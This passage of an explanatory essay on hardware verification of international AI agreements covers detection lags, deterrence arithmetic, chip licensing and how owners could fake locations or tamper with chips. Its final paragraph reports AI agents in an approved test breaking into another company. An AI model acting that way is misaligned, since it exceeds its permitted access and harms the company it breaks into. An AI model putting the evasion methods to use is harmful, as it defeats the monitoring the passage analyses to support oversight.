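That claim is about how long detection takes. The cheat has only hours if the others respond as soon as they detect the breach. In Aarne and Petrie's account, they can, because they respond by leaving the agreement too and restarting their own AI projects. This limits the cheat's lead, but it does not stop the forbidden project, and it adds another one. If the others want to stop the project by inspection under the draft treaty, the cheat has those hours plus up to six days, or indefinitely if the Council cannot agree.

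Quick detection can still deter cheating. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 150 to a state, keeping the present balance of power is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If being the first to cheat gives the state a 75 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 112.5 on average, which is more than keeping the balance. If early detection reduces that chance to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 90, which is less. Aarne and Petrie add the danger that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and calculate that a perceived risk of as little as 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

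Chips could also block forbidden work automatically, which would cut the response lag to zero without anyone having to identify the violator. But one state might secretly bypass the block, and the others would then need time to unlock their own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that checking compliance would probably be more stable than enforcing it inside the chip, unless a cheating state could win within hours.

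*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed this technology when most of it did not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research, although one version of the secure processor might be ready to add to existing chips in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues still thought that remote monitoring probably had flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. Until remote monitoring improves, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

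Even good chips would leave some breaches unattributed. A government could hide several thousand of them and claim that they had gone missing, and outsiders could not tell whether this was true. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate. With weekly licences, missing chips would stop working within seven days, whoever had them. But Scher and Thiergart warn that owners who extract a chip's secret key can fake its location. Tampering during manufacture may also go unnoticed. If inspectors test one finished device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

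The chips also cannot show what people or agents do with the results of a computation. In July, OpenAI's chips were running a test that the company had approved. Even with a perfect record of the chips' work, an inspector would have needed Hugging Face's logs to learn that the agents had broken into another company.
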